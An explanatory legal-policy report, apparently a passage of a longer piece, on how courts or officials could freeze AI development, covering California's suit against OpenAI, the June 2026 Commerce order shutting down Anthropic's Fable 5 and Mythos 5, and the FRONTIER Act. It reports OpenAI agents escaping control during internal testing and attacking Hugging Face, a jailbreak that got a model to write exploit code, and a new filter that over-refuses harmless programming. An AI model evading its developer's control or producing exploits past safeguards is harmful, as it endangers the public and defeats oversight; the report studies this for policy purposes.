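Two searches of news coverage found no report that Bonta had asked for a temporary restraining order or a preliminary injunction, the two main ways to stop something before trial. Courts normally grant the kind of injunction sought in the complaint at the end of a case. To get one sooner, the state would have to request it separately and support the request with evidence.

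This is a little surprising, because the complaint describes the control of advanced AI models as "a real and urgent concern". Bonta may think he won't have enough evidence until OpenAI answers his subpoena, or that its new safeguards would make an urgent request hard to win. But he sued four months after the attack, and waiting longer could weaken a later request, because judges often take delay as a sign that a case isn't urgent.

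### What a judge could order before trial

#### Temporary restraining orders

A temporary restraining order keeps things as they are for a few days or weeks. Under section 527 of California's Code of Civil Procedure, a judge can issue one without notice only if the applicant would suffer great or irreparable injury before the other side could be heard. The applicant's lawyer must also swear that they told the other side about the application, or explain why they didn't. The state's court rules normally require notice by 10 a.m. on the court day before the hearing.

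If the judge makes the order without notice, a hearing on a preliminary injunction must normally follow within 15 days, or 22 if there is a good reason. This hearing serves the same purpose as the return date in England. A California judge could therefore pause a training run for up to about three weeks on fairly limited evidence, but after that the state would have to justify the pause at a hearing where OpenAI could respond.

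#### Preliminary injunctions

A preliminary injunction can last until trial. The judge considers how likely the applicant is to win and whether the applicant would suffer more without the order than the defendant would under it.

Public authorities have an advantage here. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a dispute over a waste-disposal site, the California Supreme Court held that if a government is enforcing a law that specifically provides for injunctions and will probably win, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. If the defendant shows that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm, the judge must compare the actual harm to each side.

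The Unfair Competition Law provides for injunctions, so Bonta could rely on this presumption. OpenAI would presumably reply that a long pause would cost it customers, staff and its position against rivals. But it would struggle to argue that a week's pause would be ruinous, because it has already chosen to take one.

Private claimants do not get this presumption. A federal judge refused to grant Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, a preliminary injunction over the company's structure, Law360 reported.

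#### Bonds

American courts usually ask for a bond where an English court would ask for an undertaking in damages. Under section 529 of California's Code of Civil Procedure, an applicant for a preliminary injunction must promise to pay for the losses the injunction causes if the court finally decides that the applicant was not entitled to it. The judge caps the amount in advance, whereas the English undertaking is normally unlimited. The cap makes it easier for a claimant with limited funds to apply, but the defendant bears any loss above it.

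Section 995.220 exempts California's public authorities from giving a bond, both for injunctions and for the appointment of receivers. The exemption goes further than the rule in Hoffmann-La Roche, which leaves an English judge some discretion. If Bonta obtained a pause and then lost at trial, OpenAI would have no bond to claim against.

#### Appeals

The wording of an injunction can decide whether it applies during an appeal. In California, an appeal normally suspends an order to do something new, but not an order that only forbids something. An order to build a better monitoring system, or to hand the weights to a custodian, might be suspended for months while OpenAI appealed. An order not to run a particular test would be more likely to stay in force. OpenAI's lawyers might argue that an order to halt a training run already under way also requires something new, because it changes the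 existing state of affairs.

### A receiver under the Unfair Competition Law

Section 17203 of California's Business and Professions Code allows a court to make any orders or judgments, "including the appointment of a receiver", needed to prevent unfair competition or to return money or property that someone obtained through it.

The section has two advantages over provisional liquidation for anyone who wants to pause an AI project. The state does not have to show that the company is insolvent or should be closed. The section also applies to practices rather than assets, so a judge could in principle appoint a receiver to make sure a dangerous kind of testing stops.

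A judge could put a receiver in charge of only the computers and passwords that OpenAI uses for its riskiest tests, while the directors continued to run ChatGPT. The Australian court similarly appointed receivers over Accolade's property and left its accounting business to carry on. California's Code of Civil Procedure bars anyone with an interest in the case from serving as receiver unless the parties agree in writing. This would rule out the kind of overlap that caused trouble in the Krejci case.

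But a judge would probably refuse to appoint a receiver at this stage. California courts treat receivership as a drastic remedy and expect the applicant to show that a milder one would not work. In the Twinwin case, London Bridging had already ignored a court order, but no court has made an injunction against OpenAI. If OpenAI has failed to comply with a subpoena, the usual next step is to ask a court to enforce it.

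A receiver might also be the wrong remedy for what went wrong in July. The custodians in the earlier cases replaced managers whom the courts did not trust. Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public, but much of his complaint is that the company could not control its own agents. An insolvency lawyer or accountant would be no better at containing them. A receiver would be more useful if OpenAI's managers refused to stop a test, or hid one, because switching off a set of computers requires authority more than expertise.

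For the problem Bonta describes, an injunction with an independent technical monitor would probably be better. The monitor could check what OpenAI was running and report to the judge, who could consider a receiver if the company evaded the order.

A California receiver would also have no automatic authority over property in other states, and an AI developer may keep its weights in data centres in several of them. The judge could order OpenAI to act in those states, because the court has jurisdiction over the company, but a receiver might need help from local courts to take physical control of property there. The FTX liquidators had a similar problem when they held the offices in Nassau but somebody else controlled the servers.

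### Routes borrowed from company and bankruptcy law

American law also has custodians who resemble provisional liquidators more closely. None fits a solvent developer incorporated in Delaware, the state where many large American companies are registered. Both OpenAI defendants are Delaware corporations.

| Route | Who can ask | Main condition | Would it work for a solvent Delaware developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
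| Receiver under California's section 17203 | The attorney general, some local prosecutors, or a private claimant who has lost money or property | A receiver is necessary to stop an unfair practice or restore property | Possibly, but a judge would try milder orders first |
| Receiver pending dissolution under California's section 1803 | Someone suing to dissolve the company | The company and its shareholders would otherwise suffer before the hearing | No, because it covers California corporations |
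| Custodian under Delaware's section 226 | A stockholder | Deadlock, or an abandoned business | Not if it has a functioning board |
| Interim trustee in an involuntary bankruptcy | An interested party, once creditors have petitioned | The trustee is necessary to preserve property or prevent loss | Not while it pays its debts |

#### California's receiver pending dissolution

Section 1803 of the California Corporations Code is the closest American match to provisional liquidation. Once someone has sued to dissolve a company, the court can appoint a receiver to manage its business and preserve its property until it decides the case. The company must have a hearing first, and the applicant must give security.

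The section protects the company and its shareholders, so a fear of harm to outsiders would not be enough on its own. It is also part of the law on dissolving corporations formed in California. California's attorney general can sue to dissolve such a corporation if it has seriously broken company law or abused its powers, but a California court cannot dissolve a Delaware corporation.

#### Delaware's custodian

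Section 226 of Delaware's General Corporation Law lets the state's Court of Chancery appoint a custodian at a stockholder's request, even if the company is solvent. In 2015 the court appointed a custodian to sell TransPerfect, a profitable translation company whose two founders could not agree on how to run it. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2017.

However, a court can appoint a custodian only if the stockholders are too divided to elect directors, the directors are so divided that the business faces irreparable injury, or the company has abandoned its business. A reckless board that votes unanimously meets none of these conditions. Deadlock is particularly unlikely at OpenAI Group, because the nonprofit alone can appoint and remove the company's directors, according to JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*.

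A section 226 custodian's default duty is also wrong for pausing an AI project. Unless the court orders otherwise, the custodian's job is to continue the business, which for an AI developer includes training models.

Delaware has two other powers that come closer to pausing a project until a court can hear the case. Its Court of Chancery can appoint a receiver over a solvent company in extreme cases of fraud or gross mismanagement, though it does so to protect stockholders from serious loss. Under section 284, Delaware's attorney general can ask the court to revoke the charter of a company that has abused its powers, which resembles the English public-interest petition. But that section provides for receivers to wind up a company after it has lost its charter, not to pause its operations while the court decides.

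#### The interim trustee

Creditors can sometimes force a company into bankruptcy. Section 303 of the US Bankruptcy Code generally requires three creditors whose undisputed claims exceed the value of any collateral they hold by a total of at least $21,050. While a Chapter 7 (liquidation) petition is pending, the court can order the appointment of an interim trustee to take possession of the company's property and run its business. The company must first receive notice and a hearing.

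Involuntary bankruptcy is very like provisional liquidation, but if the company contests the petition, the creditors must normally show that it is generally not paying its debts as they fall due. A developer that pays its suppliers would therefore defeat the petition and could then claim its legal costs, along with damages if the creditors had acted in bad faith. Creditors cannot force a nonprofit, such as the OpenAI Foundation, into bankruptcy at all.

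A California judge would need to know that creditors can also force a company into bankruptcy if a custodian was appointed over its property within the previous 120 days. A broad receivership meant to last a few weeks could therefore lead to a bankruptcy nobody intended. This is another reason to confine a receiver to particular systems, although creditors might argue that even a limited appointment counts.

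### The 2025 agreement

Bonta has another source of influence over OpenAI because he supervises charities that hold assets in California. In 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation under the nonprofit's control. Bonta investigated the plans for a year and a half and obtained concessions, as he announced in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). He and OpenAI recorded the concessions on 27 October in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). Delaware's attorney general obtained separate commitments.

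Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has followed the reorganisation, counts 20 concessions across the two states. The one it considers most important requires the new company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' profits, when they make decisions about safety and security. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

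The promise may be a weaker basis for a pause than it looks. Directors would have broken it if they had allowed dangerous testing to continue to beat a rival. But Bonta would have to prove that motive, and the directors could say that staying ahead serves the mission because a less careful developer might otherwise get there first. Even if he won, the court would probably order the directors to decide again for the right reasons, and they might decide to continue testing.

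The nonprofit's power over the board is more useful in an emergency. The nonprofit could replace the company's directors without going to court, and the new directors could stop a training run the same day. But many of the same people may sit on both boards, which would weaken this power. Under the terms in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the nonprofit had a year to find at least two directors, including the head of its safety committee, who were not also on the company's board. Two independent directors could warn the rest of the nonprofit's board of a danger, but they may not have the votes to replace the company's directors.

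That committee can also halt the release of a model, but this power would not have prevented the July attack, which happened during internal testing.

The November suit does not appear to depend on the agreement. The front page of the complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. Bonta may have chosen these laws because they are easier to enforce, since Delaware law might govern a dispute about OpenAI's boards. OpenAI (2025) noted in a letter to him unresolved arguments about the extent of his authority and which state's law applied. OpenAI would almost certainly raise them again if he asked a judge to put an outsider in charge.

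### Are courts too slow?

*Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) argues that courts are generally too slow to do so. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 for using its articles to train AI models. By May 2026 the case had more than 1,300 entries on its court record and was still far from a decision. Meanwhile, businesses came to depend on AI and investors put vast sums into it. Judges become reluctant to rule against a practice once so much depends on it, so delay favours the AI companies.

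His remedies include rules from regulators, clearer legal standards and independent auditors. Congress could also create a power specifically to stop training runs, such as the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act, so that officials would not have to rely on a consumer-protection law.

But Wilf-Townsend is mainly concerned with final rulings on difficult legal questions. He describes a preliminary injunction as "a fast form of relief" and cites one that the AI developer Anthropic recently won, quickly, against the US Department of Defense. His argument about dependence also supports using interim orders early, before a model has any customers.

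California's case against Uber and Lyft is mixed evidence. The state and three cities sued the ride-hailing companies in May 2020 for treating their drivers as contractors, partly under the Unfair Competition Law. A judge in the same San Francisco court granted a preliminary injunction in August, and an appeal court upheld it in October. The courts applied the presumption in favour of public authorities and were willing to order two very large companies to change how they worked. But the companies never had to comply, because the injunction was on hold during the appeal and in November voters approved a law that exempted them.

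A training run of a few months could end before a case moving at that speed led to an enforceable order. A restraining order is the only one of these remedies that the state could reliably get in time, and it could get one within days if it had the evidence.

Evidence is therefore a bigger obstacle than court procedure. Bonta cannot ask a judge to stop a particular training run unless he knows it exists and has some reason to think it is dangerous. He says OpenAI has not given him details of all the incidents it knows about. The most useful interim order he could seek now may be one that makes the company answer his subpoena.

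## The June 2026 shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: a real freeze, ordered without a court

On Friday 12 June 2026, five months before California sued OpenAI, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep its two newest Claude models away from foreign nationals. The department did not ask a judge first. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening, and most users could not use them again until 1 July. The episode is good evidence that a developer can stop and restart a deployment quickly, and it also shows what an interim freeze looks like without the safeguards that courts attach to one.

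### Why a rule about foreigners shut everyone out

Anthropic had released the models three days earlier. Both use the same underlying model, with different safeguards. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters to block dangerous requests, including those for help with hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems.

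According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after it learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. Fable identified several software weaknesses for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one.

The Commerce Department sent a letter imposing a licence requirement, with immediate effect, under export-control law, which restricts what American companies may send abroad. Under that law, giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. The order therefore covered a customer in Paris, a French student in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

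Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time. It could not safely guess, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance, as Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). By 10:29 p.m., ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) was reporting that both models were offline. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online.

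A narrower order might have spared many American customers. Two weeks after the order, the government let approved organisations use Mythos again, which suggests Anthropic could have kept serving at least some customers from the start.

### What the government said about its reasons

Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries might use the models. He did not explain how or identify the military uses he had in mind. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he cited a rule about military intelligence users in a short list of countries, but applied the ban to foreigners of every nationality. Anthropic said on the day that it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak.

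David Sacks, formerly the White House's senior adviser on AI, gave a fuller public explanation, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises. Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that it could help make a cyber weapon work. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) also cites a report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

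The government had a reasonable case for acting quickly. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software weaknesses than all but the most skilled human experts. The filters were the main thing keeping those abilities from the public, and an official who had just seen someone get past them could not know what else a determined attacker might unlock. Anthropic could switch a model back on, but nobody could undo a successful attack on a hospital or a power grid. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* makes this argument for stopping access first and judging the technical merits later. A judge who appoints a provisional liquidator before trial reasons similarly.

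The evidence about this jailbreak favours Anthropic. The company gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and models from two competitors, and all eight could do it. If that is right, withdrawing Fable denied attackers very little. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position. The company also says that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation thought its safeguards extraordinarily strong, before and after it changed them. A pause of a few days may still have been reasonable, but eighteen days is harder to justify.

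The government's motives were also open to question. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. An applicant with a duty of full and frank disclosure would have had to tell a judge about this history.

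S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks" and not, as some had suggested, on a phone call. Other departments had not reviewed the order first, because the law did not require them to.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he allowed organisations on an approved list to use Mythos 5, and let their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use it too. Bove puts the list at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The public still could not use Fable.

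By then Anthropic had been meeting officials for two weeks and had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Lutnick withdrew the order on the evening of 30 June. In his letter, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases, including for future models.

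Anthropic's own list of commitments was more specific:

- Before it releases a model that advances abilities relevant to national security, government testers will get early access to the model and its safeguards.
- It will tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
- It will help develop a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

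Some of these continued work that Anthropic was already doing with the government, so the order did not produce all of them. But the promises about future models go well beyond fixing one jailbreak. Anthropic was in a weak position to refuse, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public while the government kept its best models offline. If it had made the same promises to a court, a judge could have asked what each one had to do with the danger.

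The shutdown order may also influence companies that never receive one. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, but Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not take part. OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained about the government "picking the customers".

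### Who went to court

Anthropic was already suing over the supply-chain designation, but there is no report that it sued over the June order, although one of its customers did. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion, a small Californian company that makes software for lawyers, filed its complaint in a federal court in Washington on 23 June. Legion asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime.

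Legion argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers under export law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The government's main difficulty is that Fable's users receive only its answers, never the model itself. Harvard Law Review's essay concludes that treating this as an export is "a considerable stretch", because the department has generally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. In January the House passed a bill to extend those rules to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the rules clearly covered it already.

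Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. He thinks it had a plausible legal framework, because the rules also control information needed to develop certain restricted products, and a model's answers might contain such information. That reasoning would more easily justify blocking dangerous answers than banning all foreigners from using the model. The department might reply that it could not trust the filters to separate dangerous answers from safe ones.

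A search found no ruling in Legion's case. Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, which probably removed most of the reason for an urgent hearing. The department could therefore send a similar letter to another developer before any court decides whether the first one was lawful.

### How the order compares with provisional liquidation

| Safeguard | Provisional liquidation | The June order |
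|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The applicant shows a judge its evidence and points out the weaknesses | The department relied on its own assessment |
| Reasons | The judge gives reasons, often in a published judgment | A confidential letter named a danger without giving evidence for it |
| Early review | The company can contest the appointment at a return date | The order lasted "until further notice", and Anthropic could ask the same department for a licence |
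| Compensation | A private applicant usually gives an undertaking in damages, but a public body enforcing the law usually does not | None reported |
| Control of the business | The court's custodian takes over | Anthropic's managers stayed in charge |

The lack of compensation matters least, since an English court would probably not have required the government to promise any either. The lack of a return date is more serious. A Californian judge acting without notice could also have frozen the models for eighteen days before a hearing, but the government would have known from the start that it had to justify the freeze to the court by a fixed date.

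The court in the Twinwin case appointed provisional liquidators the day after the application, so urgency does not explain why nobody asked a judge here. Secrecy is a better reason, because publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers, but a court could have sat in private, as the Twinwin judge did. The main factual dispute was also unusually easy to check. An independent expert could have given Amazon's prompts to other models and told the judge within days whether Fable had done anything special.

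The more likely explanation is that the department did not need a judge. Export law already allowed it to act by letter. Just Security notes that such letters had been used before, but never to cover every foreign national in the world.

Anthropic objected to the procedure, but it wants the government to be able to stop a dangerous release under a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Several bills in Congress would create an explicit power to do this, including one described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*.

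The order worked without a custodian. Anthropic disagreed with it but obeyed within hours, and its customers could see that the models were gone. A court would have little reason to replace the management of a developer like this.

### How quickly access came back

Anthropic restored access to Fable the day after Lutnick withdrew the order. It only had to let users back in. GovConWire reported that Anthropic was still working to restore the models on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms after its own services were back.

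Customers got a slightly different product. The new filter more often mistakes harmless requests for dangerous ones during routine programming, and Fable then passes them to the less capable Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it would try to reduce these errors. They may annoy programmers, but this lasting effect is small compared with what usually happens to a trading company in provisional liquidation.

Mythos came back in stages. At the end of June, Anthropic was still negotiating access for some of the American and foreign organisations in its programme for cybersecurity defenders.

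### What customers lost

The best-documented loss is that customers went without the two models for between two and three weeks. One customer, the UK's AI Security Institute, was testing the models for dangerous behaviour when it lost access. A freeze meant to reduce risk should probably exempt those who are measuring that risk.

Customers who had built Fable into their own software also had work to do. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised them to find every program that called the models, redirect it, perhaps to Opus 4.8, and check whether their contracts and internal rules allowed the substitute. This is a law firm's advice, so it doesn't show how many companies switched or what it cost them.

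Legion claimed much greater harm. It said the shutdown was an "existential" threat, its Canadian developers could not do their jobs, and it was falling behind competitors and would never catch up. No court has tested these claims. The strongest of them are open to doubt because Fable had been available for only three days when Anthropic switched it off, and Legion could still use Anthropic's older models.

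The short time on the market probably limited the losses. The same order a year later, after hospitals and banks had rebuilt their systems around Fable, would have done far more damage.

#### Anthropic's revenue

There is no published figure for what the shutdown cost Anthropic. In the prospectus for its share sale, the company warned that a shutdown could happen again and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It also warned of "material revenue losses", but that warning referred to the government's actions earlier in the year, when the president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models.

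Anthropic's revenue rose 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considered this slow by the company's standards and blamed stronger competition, unpopular models, customers' concerns about how long Anthropic kept their data, and possibly the season. He did not mention the shutdown. These figures are a poor measure of the shutdown's immediate cost, because almost all of the shutdown fell in the second quarter and customers who moved to Opus 4.8 were still paying Anthropic.

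Some people feared the shutdown would spoil the share sale. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) left its central forecast almost unchanged but gave higher odds to very bad outcomes. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch had predicted. The result might have been different if the freeze had lasted longer.

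### What the order did not stop

The order restricted who could access two finished models. There is no report that it required Anthropic to stop training new ones, and American employees could still use Fable and Mythos inside the company. Anthropic lost some sales and goodwill, but it did not have to leave its chips idle or let competitors get ahead on the next model. Its losses from the June shutdown are therefore a poor guide to what a developer would lose by halting a training run.

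The order did restrict internal use in one way, because foreign employees could not work with the models until 26 June. Rozenshtein warned that this could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Anthropic still trained its new filter, but an order like this should let the developer's safety staff keep working, whatever their nationality.

These limits made sense if the danger came from foreign hackers. But cutting off customers would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack a month later, which came from an internal test at OpenAI. An order to stop internal tests or a training run would also be harder to check, because nobody outside the company would notice if the work continued.

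## The FRONTIER Act and rival bills: interim freezes written for AI

When the Commerce Department stopped Anthropic's models in June 2026, it relied on an export law that Congress had not written for AI. British and US politicians have proposed powers designed specifically to halt AI. A group of British MPs had proposed a shutdown power by early June, and members of the US House introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act in July. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. All four were still proposals that autumn. They differ mainly in whether a judge must approve a freeze before it starts.

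### What the Secretary of Commerce would have to find

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, is the most detailed of the four. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's work on a frontier model, its release of the model or its internal use of it. The Secretary would have to find that the activity presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

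A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of these things:

- helping someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, with assistance that is not publicly available
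- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". On a literal reading, the risk has to exist now but the catastrophe could be months away, so the Secretary could stop a training run because the finished model would probably be dangerous. A developer would reply that "imminent" must mean something stricter, and a court might agree. The definition matters because an unfinished model is the easiest thing to freeze but the hardest to present as an immediate threat.

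Another doubt is whether the definition of a frontier model covers unfinished training runs. It requires that the model "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations and that someone has made it available or used it in commerce. A developer halfway through a run could argue that its model does not qualify yet. The sponsors probably meant to include unfinished runs, since the bill applies to companies that have "initiated the training" of a frontier model and lets the Secretary suspend "development". They could remove the doubt by adding a sentence to the definition.

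The June dispute would also have been hard to settle under these definitions. Anthropic's best evidence was that eight other models could write the same exploit as Fable. The bill excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model), so Anthropic's comparison would not have met that exception. Anthropic could still have argued that help from the eight other models was "publicly available" assistance.

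#### Where the evidence would come from

California's attorney general cannot ask a judge to stop a training run he does not know about. The FRONTIER Act addresses this problem for the biggest companies. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department and give it access to the company's records. If the organisation decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, but the Secretary would not have to act on the warning.

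Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation think tank, supports the bill but points out that a research company could spend well over $10 billion before earning any revenue, and so escape this level of inspection. The Secretary could still issue an emergency order against the company, but might learn of the danger too late.

### From a provisional order to a final one

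The Secretary could start with a provisional order, which would require only a "preliminary determination" that the risk exists. The written findings and technical assessment could come later. The Secretary would normally have to warn the developer first and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem. If the risk was too imminent for that, the Secretary could skip the warning, but would have to explain why in writing and offer the developer a chance to fix the problem soon after the order took effect.

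A provisional order would last 45 days at most, and the Secretary could not issue another on the same facts. To continue the freeze, the Secretary would have to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed, with a written statement of the facts and reasons. A final order would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but every renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at that point.

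An order could be limited to particular users, purposes or ways of accessing the model, or apply only while a specified safeguard was missing. The Secretary could therefore keep a model from the public but leave it available to safety testers, some of whom lost access in June.

Each order would have to state what would end it and describe any fix that would remove the danger. The Secretary would have to lift the order once the developer met the stated conditions or the imminent risk had passed. The developer could apply to have the order lifted at any time and would get an answer within 14 days. If the Secretary refused, later applications would need to rest largely on new facts.

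#### Copies and successors

A developer could evade an order that named only one set of weights by training the model a little more and renaming it. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an order would therefore also apply to any model made by changing the frozen model's weights, including by compressing them or merging them with another model's. It would also cover later models trained "in substantial part" on the frozen model's outputs. If a developer was using one model to produce training data for the next, a freeze on the first could therefore delay its successor too.

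The order would bind the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knew about it and helped the developer break it. A cloud company that kept supplying chips for a forbidden training run could be liable.

Section 8 does not require the developer to preserve the weights. It also gives the government no power to inspect data centres, so the government would need another way to check that a training run had stopped. For the largest companies, the independent verification organisation could probably do this.

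### When a judge could first review the freeze

The developer would have 10 days from receiving a provisional order to ask for an expedited hearing. An officer chosen by the Secretary could conduct the hearing, so the department that imposed the freeze would also decide whether it was justified. The Secretary would have to give the developer all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supported it. A decision would be due within 30 days of the request.

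No court could review or suspend a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. The table shows what would happen if the Commerce Department acted without notice and both sides used all the time available.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer receives the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 3 | Last day for the Secretary to send Congress a copy |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing |
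| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide after the hearing |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has issued a final one. If so, the developer can go to court |
| 55 | Last day for the court to set a timetable, if the developer sued on day 45 |
| 135 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

A developer could ask for a hearing on day 1. The Secretary would then have to decide by day 31, and the provisional order would lapse seven days after the decision. The Secretary would have to issue any final order by day 38, so asking on day 1 would bring the latest court date forward by only a week.

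A developer that did not ask for a hearing might reach court sooner, because the Secretary could issue a final order as early as day 11. But the Secretary could also wait until day 45, and the developer would have given up its best chance to see and answer the evidence.

The freeze would continue after the developer sued unless the judge suspended it. The bill directs the court to act quickly but sets no deadline for a ruling. The judge could overturn a final order only if it was "arbitrary, capricious", an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Under this standard, a judge asks whether the Secretary decided reasonably, and can uphold a decision the judge would not have made.

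The FRONTIER Act could make a developer wait 45 days for a court hearing, compared with the 15 days California normally allows.

#### Freezes that no court would review

If the Secretary never issued a final order, the provisional order would lapse on its own, and the bill would give the developer no ordinary way to challenge it in court. The June freeze lasted 18 days, well within the time a provisional order could last. A Secretary could use a provisional order to win promises from a developer, as the Commerce Department did from Anthropic, and lift it before the developer could go to court. The ban on repeated orders would limit this tactic to one use on any set of facts.

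The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office mentions that developers could go to court but omits the bar on reviewing provisional orders. This is unfortunate because a provisional order would be the only freeze some developers face.

Section 8 would be the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If they ignored its procedures, their action would be unenforceable and the developer could sue. A developer might also argue that this rule covers a provisional order issued without the required explanation. The government would point to the explicit ban on reviewing provisional orders, and would probably win.

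The exclusivity rule might not prevent another order like the one in June either. An official could cite the danger of use by foreign military intelligence, as Lutnick did, and deny that the action was about catastrophic risk.

State courts would keep much of their power. The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose risks, report incidents or submit to outside audits, but it would preserve general laws that do not target AI developers, such as those California relies on in its suit against OpenAI. OpenAI might still argue that the bill would bar a state judge from making the company accept an independent technical monitor.

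### Penalties and compensation

Anyone who broke an emergency order could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $183 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so the maximum daily penalty for one continuing violation would be little more than 5% of its daily revenue. A developer close to an important result might decide to pay. Prison would probably deter its managers more, since people who wilfully broke an order, or directed others to, could face up to 10 years.

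The US attorney general could also ask a federal court to enforce the order. If the developer had broken it, or was about to, the court would have to order compliance. This would also apply to provisional orders, so a judge could have to enforce a freeze that the bill barred the judge from reviewing.

Section 8 does not require the government to give an undertaking in damages or a bond, and it provides no compensation for a mistaken freeze. This matches the English rule in Hoffmann-La Roche and California's exemption for public authorities, but in those systems a judge normally decides whether to grant the order. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could lose 45 days of work because of an official's mistake, without a judge reviewing the evidence.

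Customers would have even less protection, because only the developer could ask for the administrative hearing or apply to have the order lifted. The bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones, so a company like Legion, which sued over the June shutdown, might not learn the official reason for a short freeze.

### Three other designs

#### Anthropic's draft: a court decides first

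*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a threshold close to the FRONTIER Act's. The government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

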